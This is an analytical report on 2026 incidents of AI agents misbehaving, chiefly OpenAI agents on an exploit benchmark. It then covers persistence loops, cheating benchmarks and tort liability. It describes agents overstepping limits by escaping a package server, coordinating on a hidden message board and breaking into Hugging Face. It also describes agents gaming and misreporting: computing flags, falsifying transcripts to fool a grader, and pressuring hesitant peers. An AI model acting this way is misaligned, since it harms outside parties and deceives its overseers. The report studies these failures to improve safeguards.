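The June 27 advice was poor even without hindsight, because the responders had already seen agents using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. But stopping that run wouldn't by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents that carried it out started on or after July 7.

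The restart mattered more. Before restarting, OpenAI closed the flaws it knew about, removed a shared login and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the agents' messages. It did not work out why the agents had used the flaws and the login, much as Knight Capital had fixed one trading fault without looking for others. By early on July 8, agents had got back on the internet through a different flaw.

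One team at OpenAI noticed the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about it or see why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as OpenAI missing and failing to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

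### A task with no permitted solution

OpenAI was running a benchmark of hacking skill that *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) had introduced in May. Each of the benchmark's 898 tasks gives an agent a real program with a known flaw and an input that triggers the flaw. The agent has to turn the flaw into a working attack and retrieve a flag.

A flaw that makes a program misbehave doesn't always let an attacker take control of it, and it can be hard to tell in advance which flaws will. Some of the tasks are therefore impossible, although Wijk and colleagues say the benchmark's developers didn't intend this. The agent that started the main message board spent hours on its task before concluding that it was hopeless, because the program discarded the output that the flaw affected.

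The benchmark included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Part of the reason is that agents with solvable tasks could finish and leave, while those with impossible tasks kept running and had a reason to look for help.

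The number of impossible tasks may be higher than 198. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate from the benchmark's creators of 30 to 40%, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks. OpenAI's count could be lower because its grader checked only whether an agent had the right flag. If a model got the flag through some other flaw, the task would count as solved even if the intended flaw could not be exploited.

OpenAI could not easily have removed all the unsolved tasks, because a benchmark needs tasks that earlier models couldn't do in order to measure a stronger one. But it could tell from its own results which tasks agents were most likely to get stuck on. It could have given agents working on those tasks smaller budgets or an acceptable way to give up.

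OpenAI's prompt was clearer about which methods were allowed than the prompts in Anthropic's tests. In it, OpenAI told the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. But the agents had no honest way to finish if the intended flaw did not work. OpenAI lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the main causes of the incident and says its agents rarely gave up.

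Presenting the limit as a grading rule may also have made things worse. Within hours of starting the main board, agents worked out how to calculate the flags from public information about the benchmark. They had also read the paper by Wang and colleagues, which describes a second AI that reads each transcript and rejects a flag obtained by an unrelated shortcut, so they tried to make their cheating look legitimate.

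OpenAI hadn't included that check in its version. The agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks days before the break-in, so the attack gained them nothing. The warning in the prompt was false, like Anthropic's assurance that there was no internet access. It would have been wrong to tell the agents that cheating would work, but a rule about scoring gives an agent trying to maximize its score a reason to hide a violation. It would have been better to tell the agents to leave other people's systems alone, and to say that they could report a task as impossible without penalty.

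### When a budget ends the agent but not the work

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with different budgets, and some ran for days. Wang and colleagues had allowed each agent two hours. Within that limit, the two best models solved 157 and 120 tasks, and their successful runs took 50 to 55 minutes on average. It was reasonable for OpenAI to want to measure the most its models could do, and some tasks surely need more than two hours. But the extra time goes mostly to agents that are stuck, because those that succeed have already finished.

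OpenAI found that agents set to a higher reasoning effort, which lets a model think for longer, were more likely to take part in the message board. This is good evidence that long runs are riskier, but it doesn't show that a model becomes more willing to break rules as a run goes on, since an agent that works longer also has more chances to find the board.

The agent that started the main board posted its first request for help about seven hours after discovering that it could write to the server. A two-hour limit would have ended its run long before then, though other agents had already started a smaller board that day. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages.

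About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer then gave hundreds of assignments to other agents. The project could now continue even if the founder ran out of budget, which is why a limit on each run protects outsiders only if the runs are separate.

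Agents also recruited other agents that were near their limits to run experiments. These would probably ruin the volunteer's own task but might teach the other agents something about the grader. One volunteer received permission to go ahead if it would accept "permadeath".

Ending the runs did reduce the activity. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process killed the agents. Activity had already fallen a lot by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until July 20, so nobody there can have stopped the agents to protect Hugging Face.

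### What training had rewarded

An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. The two are similar in scale, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be especially persistent and to work well with other agents. OpenAI hasn't said how many agents of each kind it launched, so the 95% figure is weak evidence that the research model was more prone to attack. Sol, which is available to the public, also took part, so an unusual prototype can't fully explain the attack.

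OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that it had rewarded the wrong behavior. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, gained control of the machine and changed the time directly, and the training system rewarded it for succeeding. In another task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a high reward.

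Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more common, and this kind of probing increased over a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks but can't easily ensure that every task has a proper solution when training at such a large scale. That is believable, but rewarding an improper solution to a broken task teaches a model to treat obstacles as things to get around. The tasks that Anthropic left out of Mythos 5's training were meant to teach a model not to treat obstacles this way.

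Persistence is a problem mainly when combined with training that rewards trespassing. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes another OpenAI model built for long tasks that was told to post its results only on Slack. Although nobody had asked it to hack anything, the model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its test environment so that it could publish the results on GitHub instead.

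OpenAI also trained the research model during the weeks when agents had a working message board and unauthorized internet access. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly steady, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. So although rebuilding the server in July removed the old messages, it probably didn't remove the model's tendency to look for such a board.

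This makes OpenAI's failure to act in late May more serious. Cutting off the board then would have fixed a fault in the harness before more training could turn it into a fault in the model. OpenAI found most of these patterns only when it reviewed the models' written reasoning after the incident. Until then, its monitoring of that reasoning had focused mainly on employees' use of coding agents, not on research runs like these. OpenAI may not have known what the training was rewarding, but it had the transcripts and could have checked.

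### What the production harness would have changed

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models compromised systems outside their task while working on ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with the harness and system prompt from its commercial products than with the simpler prompts it uses to test research models. The commercial system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer, encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harm.

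This is the best evidence that the harness designer could have prevented the attack, but it is limited. OpenAI calls the results preliminary and doesn't give the starting rate. It describes the harness as ChatGPT's in one place and as Codex's in another. It also changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show which change caused the drop. If most of the drop came from a few sentences in the prompt, the prompt author would deserve more of the blame and the harness designer less.

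A 100-fold drop also wouldn't make a test of this size safe. About 1,200 agents used the main message board. One percent of that is 12, and a single agent was enough to start it.

OpenAI had to switch off the filters that block hacking, as Anthropic and AISI did in their tests, but it did not have to leave out the commercial prompt's instruction to stay within bounds. An agent can attack its assigned target at full strength without attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI also did not have to do without its "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks risky actions before the harness carries them out. When OpenAI tried this mode on transcripts from the incident, it found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

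OpenAI also says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It designed these monitors knowing what the agents had done, so the monitors might be less effective against new behavior. Still, OpenAI had the means to make the test safer. It used several of these safeguards to protect paying customers but left them out of the test, even though the models were more dangerous there.

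The comparison doesn't excuse the model's behavior. Neither it nor Mythos 5 should have needed a prompt to leave strangers alone. OpenAI was responsible for both its model and the prompt.

### What the agents wanted

About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board took part in the attack. Tens of thousands of others never joined the board, many presumably because they never found it. Finding it made a great difference, since over 90% of 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined the attack.

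Wijk and colleagues checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often described their actions as outside the task. They found none that concluded Hugging Face was part of the exercise. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anthropic's models, by contrast, had claimed to believe that their victims were simulated.

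A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another decided not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to e-mail a researcher for access to data, because it considered this social engineering. But in all the transcripts, no agent tried to warn a human, and at most six considered it. One of them reasoned that it had no user to notify. A harness designer could easily give agents a way to report incidents like this, though they might not use it.

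Some agents also falsified parts of their own transcripts, in small experiments meant to fool the automated grader, not people. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they studied. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators.

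OpenAI and the investigators also differ on why the agents targeted Hugging Face. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said its models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. In August it still described looking up solutions as a primary cause. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked so they could trick it.

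The investigators had an AI classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as seeking a solution or the records of earlier attempts. When asked for each agent's main reason, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and the two reasons overlap, since an earlier agent's records might include both a solution and how the grader had judged it.

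Their explanation is still more convincing, because the agents already knew how to calculate the flags and didn't need to steal them. OpenAI's August account partly supports it, reporting that beliefs about the grader kept many agents working on the attack after they had the right flag. This explanation makes the agents' conduct look worse, because breaking in to learn how cheating is detected suggests that they were planning a cover-up as well as cheating. It also means that keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed their main reason for attacking.

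### Orders from other agents

An agent that found the board received requests and assignments that neither the prompt author nor any other human had written. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine at some point took on work that traced back to the newcomer with the large budget. Of the 100 agents classified, 25 joined the attack partly because another agent assigned them to it, and 21 partly to help the others.

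OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system. The agent recognized that it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concludes that its agents didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents.

In effect, each message worked as a new prompt. OpenAI had trained and launched the agents that wrote the messages, so the messages don't reduce OpenAI's blame. If an outsider had planted them to mislead the agents, some of the blame would have moved to the outsider. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to unapproved channels.

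Peer pressure helps explain why so many agents took part. But it doesn't give any of them an excuse that a human in the same position would have, because another copy of the same model had no more authority over Hugging Face's servers than they did.

### Who else could share the blame

The benchmark's authors supplied the impossible tasks and a method of generating flags that agents could work out from public information. The tasks also come with standardized prompts, so OpenAI may not have written every word of the instructions. The impossible tasks and guessable flags were weaknesses in the benchmark, but under the authors' two-hour limit, an impossible task would mostly have wasted computing time. It became dangerous when OpenAI ran the tasks for days with a weak barrier to the internet. OpenAI also left out the benchmark's check for cheating. It was familiar with the design, since two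 of its researchers are among the paper's authors and the companies involved gave feedback on the benchmark.

JFrog bears more responsibility, since the agents got out through flaws in its software. Willison noted that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight of them. But JFrog's package server, Artifactory, isn't sold as a way to contain agents. Wijk and colleagues understand that it was never explicitly designed to keep its users from seeing one another's activity or communicating. In May the agents had built their first message board without exploiting any flaw, using the shared login that OpenAI had given them.

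OpenAI could fairly say in June that it hadn't known about the flaws. That excuse was much weaker by July 7. By then it had seen its agents discover a new flaw in Artifactory and take over the server, and it had reported the flaw to JFrog. It then relied on a repaired version of Artifactory to contain more agents of the same kind, which wasn't much of a precaution because they might find another flaw.

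Hugging Face's software also had flaws, and some of its users had left their credentials where anyone could find them. Like the partner firm in the invented example, Hugging Face and these users made the break-in easier without doing anything wrong to OpenAI. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it a week before OpenAI realized that its agents were involved.

Nearly all the responsibility therefore belongs to OpenAI. It makes little difference to Hugging Face whether the prompt, the harness or the model was most at fault, because OpenAI would have to pay in each case. A prosecutor would still have to show that someone intended the access. In August, according to CyberScoop, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details about the incident, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

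The division still matters inside the company, because it determines what needs to change and whether any employee deserves blame. The on-call staff who let the June run continue made a bad decision, but they faced unfamiliar behavior, and OpenAI had no specific protocol for misaligned agents. It has since told its teams to pause a run if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Managers who test a model's ability to break into computers should have had a rule like that before the test began, so they deserve more of the blame than the people who answered the alert.

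## Experiments on when agents stop

In several of the 2026 incidents, an agent kept working on a task it couldn't finish because it had no good way to give up. Companies that make coding agents deliberately build loops that keep the agents trying. Researchers have measured what agents do when the only honest answer is that the task can't be done. In these experiments, permission to give up and the choice of model both make a large difference, so the people who set the task and the model developer each bear some responsibility.

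### What starts another turn

The best-known outer loop is named after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley wrote it as a five-line script that restarts a coding agent on the same prompt each time it finishes. In September 2025 he launched Cursed, a programming language the loop built, according to DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles*. Anthropic released its own version of the loop as a plugin that December.

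To use Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* plugin, the user writes a prompt and chooses a phrase, such as "DONE", for the agent to write when the work is complete. If the agent tries to end the session before then, the plugin blocks the exit and gives the agent the prompt again. The user can also limit the number of repetitions, but the default in the plugin's documentation is "unlimited". If the agent discovers that the task is impossible, it can either carry on or end the session by falsely writing "DONE", unless the prompt offers another way out.

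At the end of April 2026, OpenAI added a /goal command to its Codex tool. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) describes it as OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop. When a turn ends and the user hasn't typed anything new, Codex inserts a hidden prompt for the model to continue. The same model decides whether it has reached the goal (OpenAI, *Prompting*). *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, a Chinese-language analysis of the program's code, reproduces the hidden prompt. In it, OpenAI tells the model to declare itself blocked only after the same blocker has recurred for at least three goal turns in a row, and to "not redefine success around a smaller or easier task".

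Claude Code's /goal command has a second model decide when the agent should stop. That model can't open files or run commands, so it judges only what the first model has put in the conversation. A user can add "or stop after 20 turns" to the goal, but the second model has to interpret that condition, and no counter shuts the program down. Resuming a closed session resets the turn count. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* describes a similar command, for the company's Hermes agent, that combines a second model with a turn budget.

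| Tool | What starts the next turn | Who decides that the work is done | Limit on the length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ralph Loop plugin | The agent tries to exit | The agent, by writing a phrase | None unless the user sets one |
| Codex /goal | A turn ends and no user message is waiting | The agent | Optional token budget |
| Claude Code /goal | A turn ends | A second model | Optional clause in the goal |
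| Hermes /goal | A turn ends | A second model | Turn budget |

Some safeguards are on by default, but they are meant to catch idle agents. *Codex Source Dive (II)* explains that Codex doesn't start another automatic turn if the last one produced no real activity. Claude Code lets the agent stop after the loop has sent it back to work eight times in a row without a tool call, though users can raise that number. These rules keep customers from paying for an agent that is only generating text. They wouldn't catch an agent that tries one password after another, because every attempt is a tool call.

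The three-turn rule in Codex would also have worked badly in the invented example. Retrying makes sense when a server is briefly overloaded, but the partner firm's server had refused access, and nothing the agent was allowed to do would have changed that. Two more turns, each with room for many tool calls, would mostly have given the agent time to find the password. OpenAI doesn't tell the model to get around the obstacle, but a harness designer could reasonably treat a refusal differently from a breakdown.

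### Telling an agent to keep going

Much of the advice that model developers publish on writing prompts also encourages persistence. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, from 2025, recommended telling agents to "please keep going until the user's query is completely resolved". This reminder and two others, about using tools and planning, together raised the model's score on OpenAI's internal version of a coding test by close to 20%. In late 2025 Anthropic offered a sample prompt for long tasks that included the line "Always be as persistent and autonomous as possible". The prompt was meant to stop Claude from wrapping up early as it ran out of context, but the wording is much broader than that.

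OpenAI's later advice has more conditions. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* told builders to add explicit stopping conditions. GPT-6 Astra asked more questions than earlier models, so *Using GPT-6* includes prompts that make it pause less. One tells the model to persist unless an action is "clearly destructive or irreversible". Another tells it that it needs no permission for read-only actions or for anything the task strongly implies is authorized.

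Those exceptions leave a gap. Logging in to the partner's database with a colleague's password and looking around is neither destructive nor irreversible, and an agent could argue that the task implied permission. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* closes much of this gap. Its sample prompts still tell the model to "persist until you've completed the task", but they refer to authorized next steps within the task's scope, and one tells the model to make sure it has authorization. They also allow it to stop when it is concretely blocked. Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its prompting guide advises developers to state boundaries because Claude Fable 5 occasionally does things nobody requested, such as drafting e-mails.

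This advice increases the model developer's share of responsibility. The programmer's instruction, "keep trying until the tests pass", sounds careless in hindsight, but it closely resembles the starter prompt in OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, which has the agent complete the objective "without stopping until [verifiable end state]". OpenAI also calls such a run "a background task you don't need to monitor", so it can't put much blame on a customer for leaving the run unattended.

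The customer is still partly to blame, because OpenAI also says that a good goal should define what the agent mustn't change and when it should stop. gu-log's *OpenAI's Codex Goals Guide* (2026) summarizes the company's more detailed advice, which is that a goal should also list the files, tools and data the agent may use and specify when it should report that no valid path remains. A prompt author who copies the line about persistence but leaves out the limits has ignored part of that advice. Still, OpenAI can see from its own data how often people do this, and it chose which line to put in the starter prompt.

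### What agents do when the task is impossible

The invented example and several of the incidents involved impossible tasks, and *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tests how models respond to such tasks. The researchers took ordinary programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. In one version, they changed the expected answer in a single test. In another, they added a test that conflicted with an existing one, so no honest program could pass both. They told the models to follow the specification, so any model that passed all the tests must have cheated, for instance by editing the tests or writing code that recognized them.

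Researchers built tasks from real software projects and altered one test in each. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of these tasks. Stronger models generally cheated more often than weaker ones, but they didn't necessarily try to cheat more often, since a weaker model may try and fail to find a trick that works.

The researchers then gave the agents a way to stop and flag the problem for a human. On tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 less. The wording of instructions also mattered: on shorter programming puzzles, a strict instruction to stop if the tests were flawed cut GPT-5's rate from over 85% to about 1%.

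This is good evidence that prompt authors and harness designers can prevent a lot of misconduct with little effort. It agrees with what Anthropic found when it gave its research model permission to give up. But cheating on a programming test harms nobody outside the test, and a model might do that much more readily than it would break into a stranger's server. The remaining 9% is also a high rate for an operator who runs thousands of tasks.

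The models in that study are now more than a year old, but METR has tested a newer one, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

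| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| By discarding them | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the longer tasks, so every attempt at those tasks must have involved cheating. The problem therefore seems to be worst on long, difficult work, which is also where people are most likely to want a persistent agent. But METR wasn't testing impossible tasks, and it thinks the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can both affect how often a model cheats, so it's unclear from these results how much of the cheating came from the model alone.

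### Rising pressure

A loop that keeps returning an agent to a failed task puts it under a kind of pressure. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi, McAvoy and colleagues (2025) tested how a dozen models behave as pressure grows, using nearly 6,000 simulated scenarios involving dangerous subjects such as hacking and biological weapons. The model had a goal, a safe tool and a harmful tool it was not supposed to use. The safe tool kept failing, and after each failure the model received a message that raised the stakes, such as a shorter deadline or a threatened financial loss.

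On average, the models used the harmful tool in about 47% of scenarios under pressure, compared with about 19% without it. Rates under pressure ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names, the average under pressure rose to about 64%, even though the models still had information about what the tools did.

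This design makes the shortcut unusually easy, because the researchers put the forbidden tool in front of the model, whereas the agent in the invented example had to look for its password. But real agents are rarely told so clearly what is off limits. The percentages are a poor guide to how often agents do harm in normal use. The comparison between models is more useful, because all of them faced the same scenarios and one was more than seven times as likely as another to use the forbidden tool. The model developer is best placed to explain that difference.

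The pressure can also come from the goal itself. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) has 40 workplace scenarios in which the easiest way for an agent to meet its performance target is to break an ethical, legal or safety rule. Each scenario has two versions. In one, the agent is instructed to achieve the result, and in the other, the instructions only tie its performance to the target. The 12 models tested broke the rules between 1.3% and 71.4% of the time, with nine of them between 30% and 50%.

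Many of these models recognized in a separate evaluation that what they had done was wrong, and UK AISI later found the same with Mythos 5. Misunderstanding the rules therefore doesn't fully explain the violations, and a prompt author who explains the rules more clearly may still get a bad result. But at least one model almost never broke the rules, so a hard target doesn't force a model to misbehave.

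### Why "reach X" has no natural end

Decision theory gives a simple account of why an agent might never stop. Suppose an agent values success at *V*, and thinks that its chance of having succeeded is *p* if it stops now and *p′* if it takes one more step. If the step costs *c*, it is worth taking whenever

*V*(*p′* − *p*) > *c*.

Suppose the agent has run the tests and is 99% sure that they really pass, and another check would make it 99.5% sure. If checks carry no penalty, that gain justifies another check, and any further gain will justify one more. If success earns 100 points and each check loses 1, the check would gain only 0.5 points on average, less than the point it loses, so the agent stops.

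A penalty on effort also ends pointless retries on an impossible task, because permitted steps no longer improve the agent's chances. But it doesn't stop the agent from using the password. If logging in raises the chance of success from zero to 90%, the step is worth 90 and the penalty is still 1. The agent will log in unless it also counts the harm to the partner firm against the step, or the harness makes logging in impossible. A budget has the same weakness for the same reason.

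A threshold also helps, because it gives the agent a point beyond which further improvement has no value. "Make the page load in under a second" sets such a point, unlike "make the page faster". An agent trying to be certain it has reached the target can still check endlessly. If the target is out of reach, the threshold doesn't help because the agent never meets the condition for stopping.

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Satisficing reduces an agent's reward for extreme effort, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer an honest method unless the standard for "good enough" covers the method as well as the result. If the standard is only that all the tests pass, an agent can meet it by using a stolen password.

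Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) offers a stronger guarantee. A quantilizer starts from a range of actions that someone trusts, such as those a careful human contractor might take. It ranks them by how well they would achieve the goal and picks at random from the best fraction, say the top 10%. Because the agent only discards the other 90%, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was for the contractor. If the contractor would do something harmful once in 10,000 times, the agent will do so at most once in 1,000. This limit holds even if nobody has listed the harmful actions in advance.

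The proof holds only if the trusted range is safe, and nobody has an exact description of how a careful contractor would behave in every situation. The guarantee also weakens over many steps. If the agent makes a fresh choice from the top 10% at each step, a plan that needs three unusual steps in a row can become 1,000 times as likely. In the invented example, those steps were searching the files, using the password and rebuilding the table. A designer could avoid this multiplication by having the agent choose among whole plans instead of single steps, but an agent that learns as it goes can't plan everything at the start.

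Other theoretical work concerns stopping an agent from outside. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong considered an agent that learns from rewards while a human sometimes interrupts it. Because interruptions change which rewards it receives, the agent might learn to avoid them. They proved that some standard learning methods don't have this problem in the long run, and that others can be modified to remove it, assuming that the agent keeps exploring its surroundings thoroughly and that the interruption always works. A better learning method would not fix the problem in the January 2026 case, where a Claude model tried eight times to quit but had no working command to do so, or in the Hugging Face case, where nobody knew that there was something to interrupt.

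Language models aren't built to maximize a formula, so these results apply to them only loosely. The results better describe the outer loop that runs the model. A harness that makes the model try again whenever a condition is unmet behaves like the agent with no penalty for effort, however readily the model would stop on its own.

### A small risk, many times over

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful shortcut on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it makes 1,000 attempts without taking one is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one harmful shortcut is about 63%. If the harness stopped the agent after 100 attempts, the chance of at least one would be about 9.5%.

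Real attempts are not independent, because the same model faces the same obstacle each time and remembers what it has tried. This can make the risk of a long run much lower than the 63% expected from 1,000 independent attempts with a 0.1% risk each. For example, if only one project in ten contains a forgotten password, and the agent has a 1% chance per attempt of using it when it exists, the average risk on the first attempt is still 0.1%. But after 1,000 attempts, the agent has almost certainly misused the password in the projects that have one and done nothing wrong in the others, so the overall risk is about 10%.

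Dependence between attempts can also increase the risk. An agent usually tries the obvious permitted methods first, so later attempts are more likely to involve something dubious. If the risk per attempt starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 100 attempts, the chance of harm within 300 attempts is about 50%, compared with 26% if the risk stays the same. The doubling is hypothetical, but a rising risk fits the evidence. Models gave in more often in *PropensityBench* as failures and pressure mounted, and Anthropic's research model was less likely to give up once it began to question whether the internet was real. Nobody has measured how the risk grows over a long run in ordinary use, and the growth probably differs between models.

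If a million runs each carry a 0.1% risk of a harmful shortcut, the expected number of runs with one is 1,000, whether or not the risks are independent. A programmer who starts one run can reasonably expect nothing to go wrong, but the company whose model is used in all million can't, so it has a stronger duty to reduce the risk, even when each customer's share is tiny.

### What a good stopping rule contains

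The programmer could have written something like this: "Get the tests to pass by changing files in this project. Use only the accounts I have given you. If a test needs access you don't have, leave it failing and tell me why. A partial result is fine." This version takes perhaps 20 seconds longer to type than the original. It states the goal, limits how the agent can pursue it, and lets the agent stop and report honestly if it can't succeed.

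The harness should enforce whatever limits it can without relying on the model. freeCodeCamp recommends fixed limits on turns and tokens that the program checks before each call to the model, because a check made after a call is too late to prevent it. Hightower (2026) adds a test for repetition in *Agent Loop Stopping Conditions*, citing an open-source loop that stops after the agent makes the same call with the same inputs five times in a row. This helps with an agent that is merely stuck, but it would miss one that tries a different password each time, because the inputs change. A separate rule should end the run or call a human when the agent is refused access.

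Hightower also argues that a model shouldn't certify its own work, because it will overlook the misunderstandings that led to its mistakes. A second model is better, provided that it checks the methods as well as the result. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests adding any constraints that matter to the goal, such as "no other test file is modified", which the second model can then check. The second model checks only after the turn has ended, so it can stop an agent from continuing after a break-in but can't prevent the break-in. When several agents work together, as at OpenAI, the limits should cover the whole project.

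The usual objection to stopping agents early is that they leave useful work undone, and it is a strong one. OpenAI's persistence reminder was part of a large improvement in coding, and Anthropic excluded some tasks that taught models to accept failure from Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared that the tasks made models lazy. The security company Trail of Bits has used goal-based prompting to look for bugs in open-source software. *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that an agent turned projects' past vulnerabilities into search rules, each of which had to detect the vulnerable version of the code and ignore the repaired one. The rules flagged 11 similar problems elsewhere. Another run found two potentially serious flaws in Keycloak, a program that manages logins. A limit of 20 turns might well have prevented some of this work.

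But the objection applies mainly to short budgets. It is much weaker against letting an agent report that no permitted route remains, because continuing past that point can produce only wasted effort or forbidden work. The drawback is that an agent may wrongly decide a solvable task is impossible. Trail of Bits gets good results partly by writing specific success criteria, and a prompt author can be equally specific about when the agent should give up. If it gives up by mistake, the user can read its report, supply the missing account or correct the misunderstanding, and start it again. At worst, the mistake wastes a night, which is a smaller loss than that of the partner firm's records, and it falls on the person who chose to run the agent.

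## Negligence and product liability applied to a looping agent

A company whose server an agent has damaged can sue for negligence without proving that anyone intended the break-in. It must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of harm the defendant has to pay for. If a business sold the agent, the victim may also have a claim under product liability law. Courts have barely begun to apply these rules to agents, so a hypothetical lawsuit is the easiest way to see how they might work.

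A shop owner buys a purchasing agent from a harness company, which built it around another company's model. The owner types "keep trying until the supplier's price list is downloaded" and goes home. The supplier's server rejects the login because the owner's account has lapsed. The agent tries to stop and report this, but the harness prompts it to continue. It then logs in to an administrator account that still has its default password, downloads the list and, in the process, corrupts the supplier's order-processing database.

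The supplier sues the owner, the harness company and the model developer for $1 million. It wants $400,000 for repairing the server and rebuilding its records, $450,000 for profits lost while it couldn't take orders, and $150,000 for investigating the break-in. It accuses the owner of setting no limits and the harness company of treating a refusal as a reason to try again. It accuses the developer of releasing the model even though its own tests had shown that the model sometimes got around access controls.

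### Three causes of one break-in

American courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under Section 26, conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This is the usual test, known as the "but-for" test. Any limit on liability comes in a separate step. *Causation in the Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this division as the conventional view.

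All three defendants probably count as causes. Without the prompt there would have been no run, without the outer loop the agent would have stopped at the refusal, and a model with better training would have left the administrator account alone. Showing that another defendant was also a cause doesn't help any of them.

But the supplier must connect the harm to each defendant's carelessness. Asking for a price list wasn't careless, so the claim against the owner depends on whether the agent would have stayed out if the owner had set limits. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this requirement will often defeat claims against developers, because it is hard to prove that more safety testing would have prevented a particular failure. Ramakrishnan replies in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz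 v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

Reruns like those Anthropic and UK AISI made after their incidents could also serve as evidence. Suppose experts rerun the task and the agent breaks in 80% of the time with the original prompt but 30% of the time with a limit added. Assuming the limit never provokes a break-in itself, it would have prevented about 50 of every 80 break-ins, or 62.5%. That meets the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". If the rate fell only to 50%, the limit would have prevented 37.5% of the break-ins, and the supplier would fail on this point unless the court relaxed the standard.

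The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by a senior judge, issued a non-binding statement on English law and AI harms in July 2026. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the UKJT expects expert witnesses to fill some gaps in the evidence by running experiments. If the harness company should have kept logs and didn't, an English court may judge the supplier's evidence generously and the harness company's critically.

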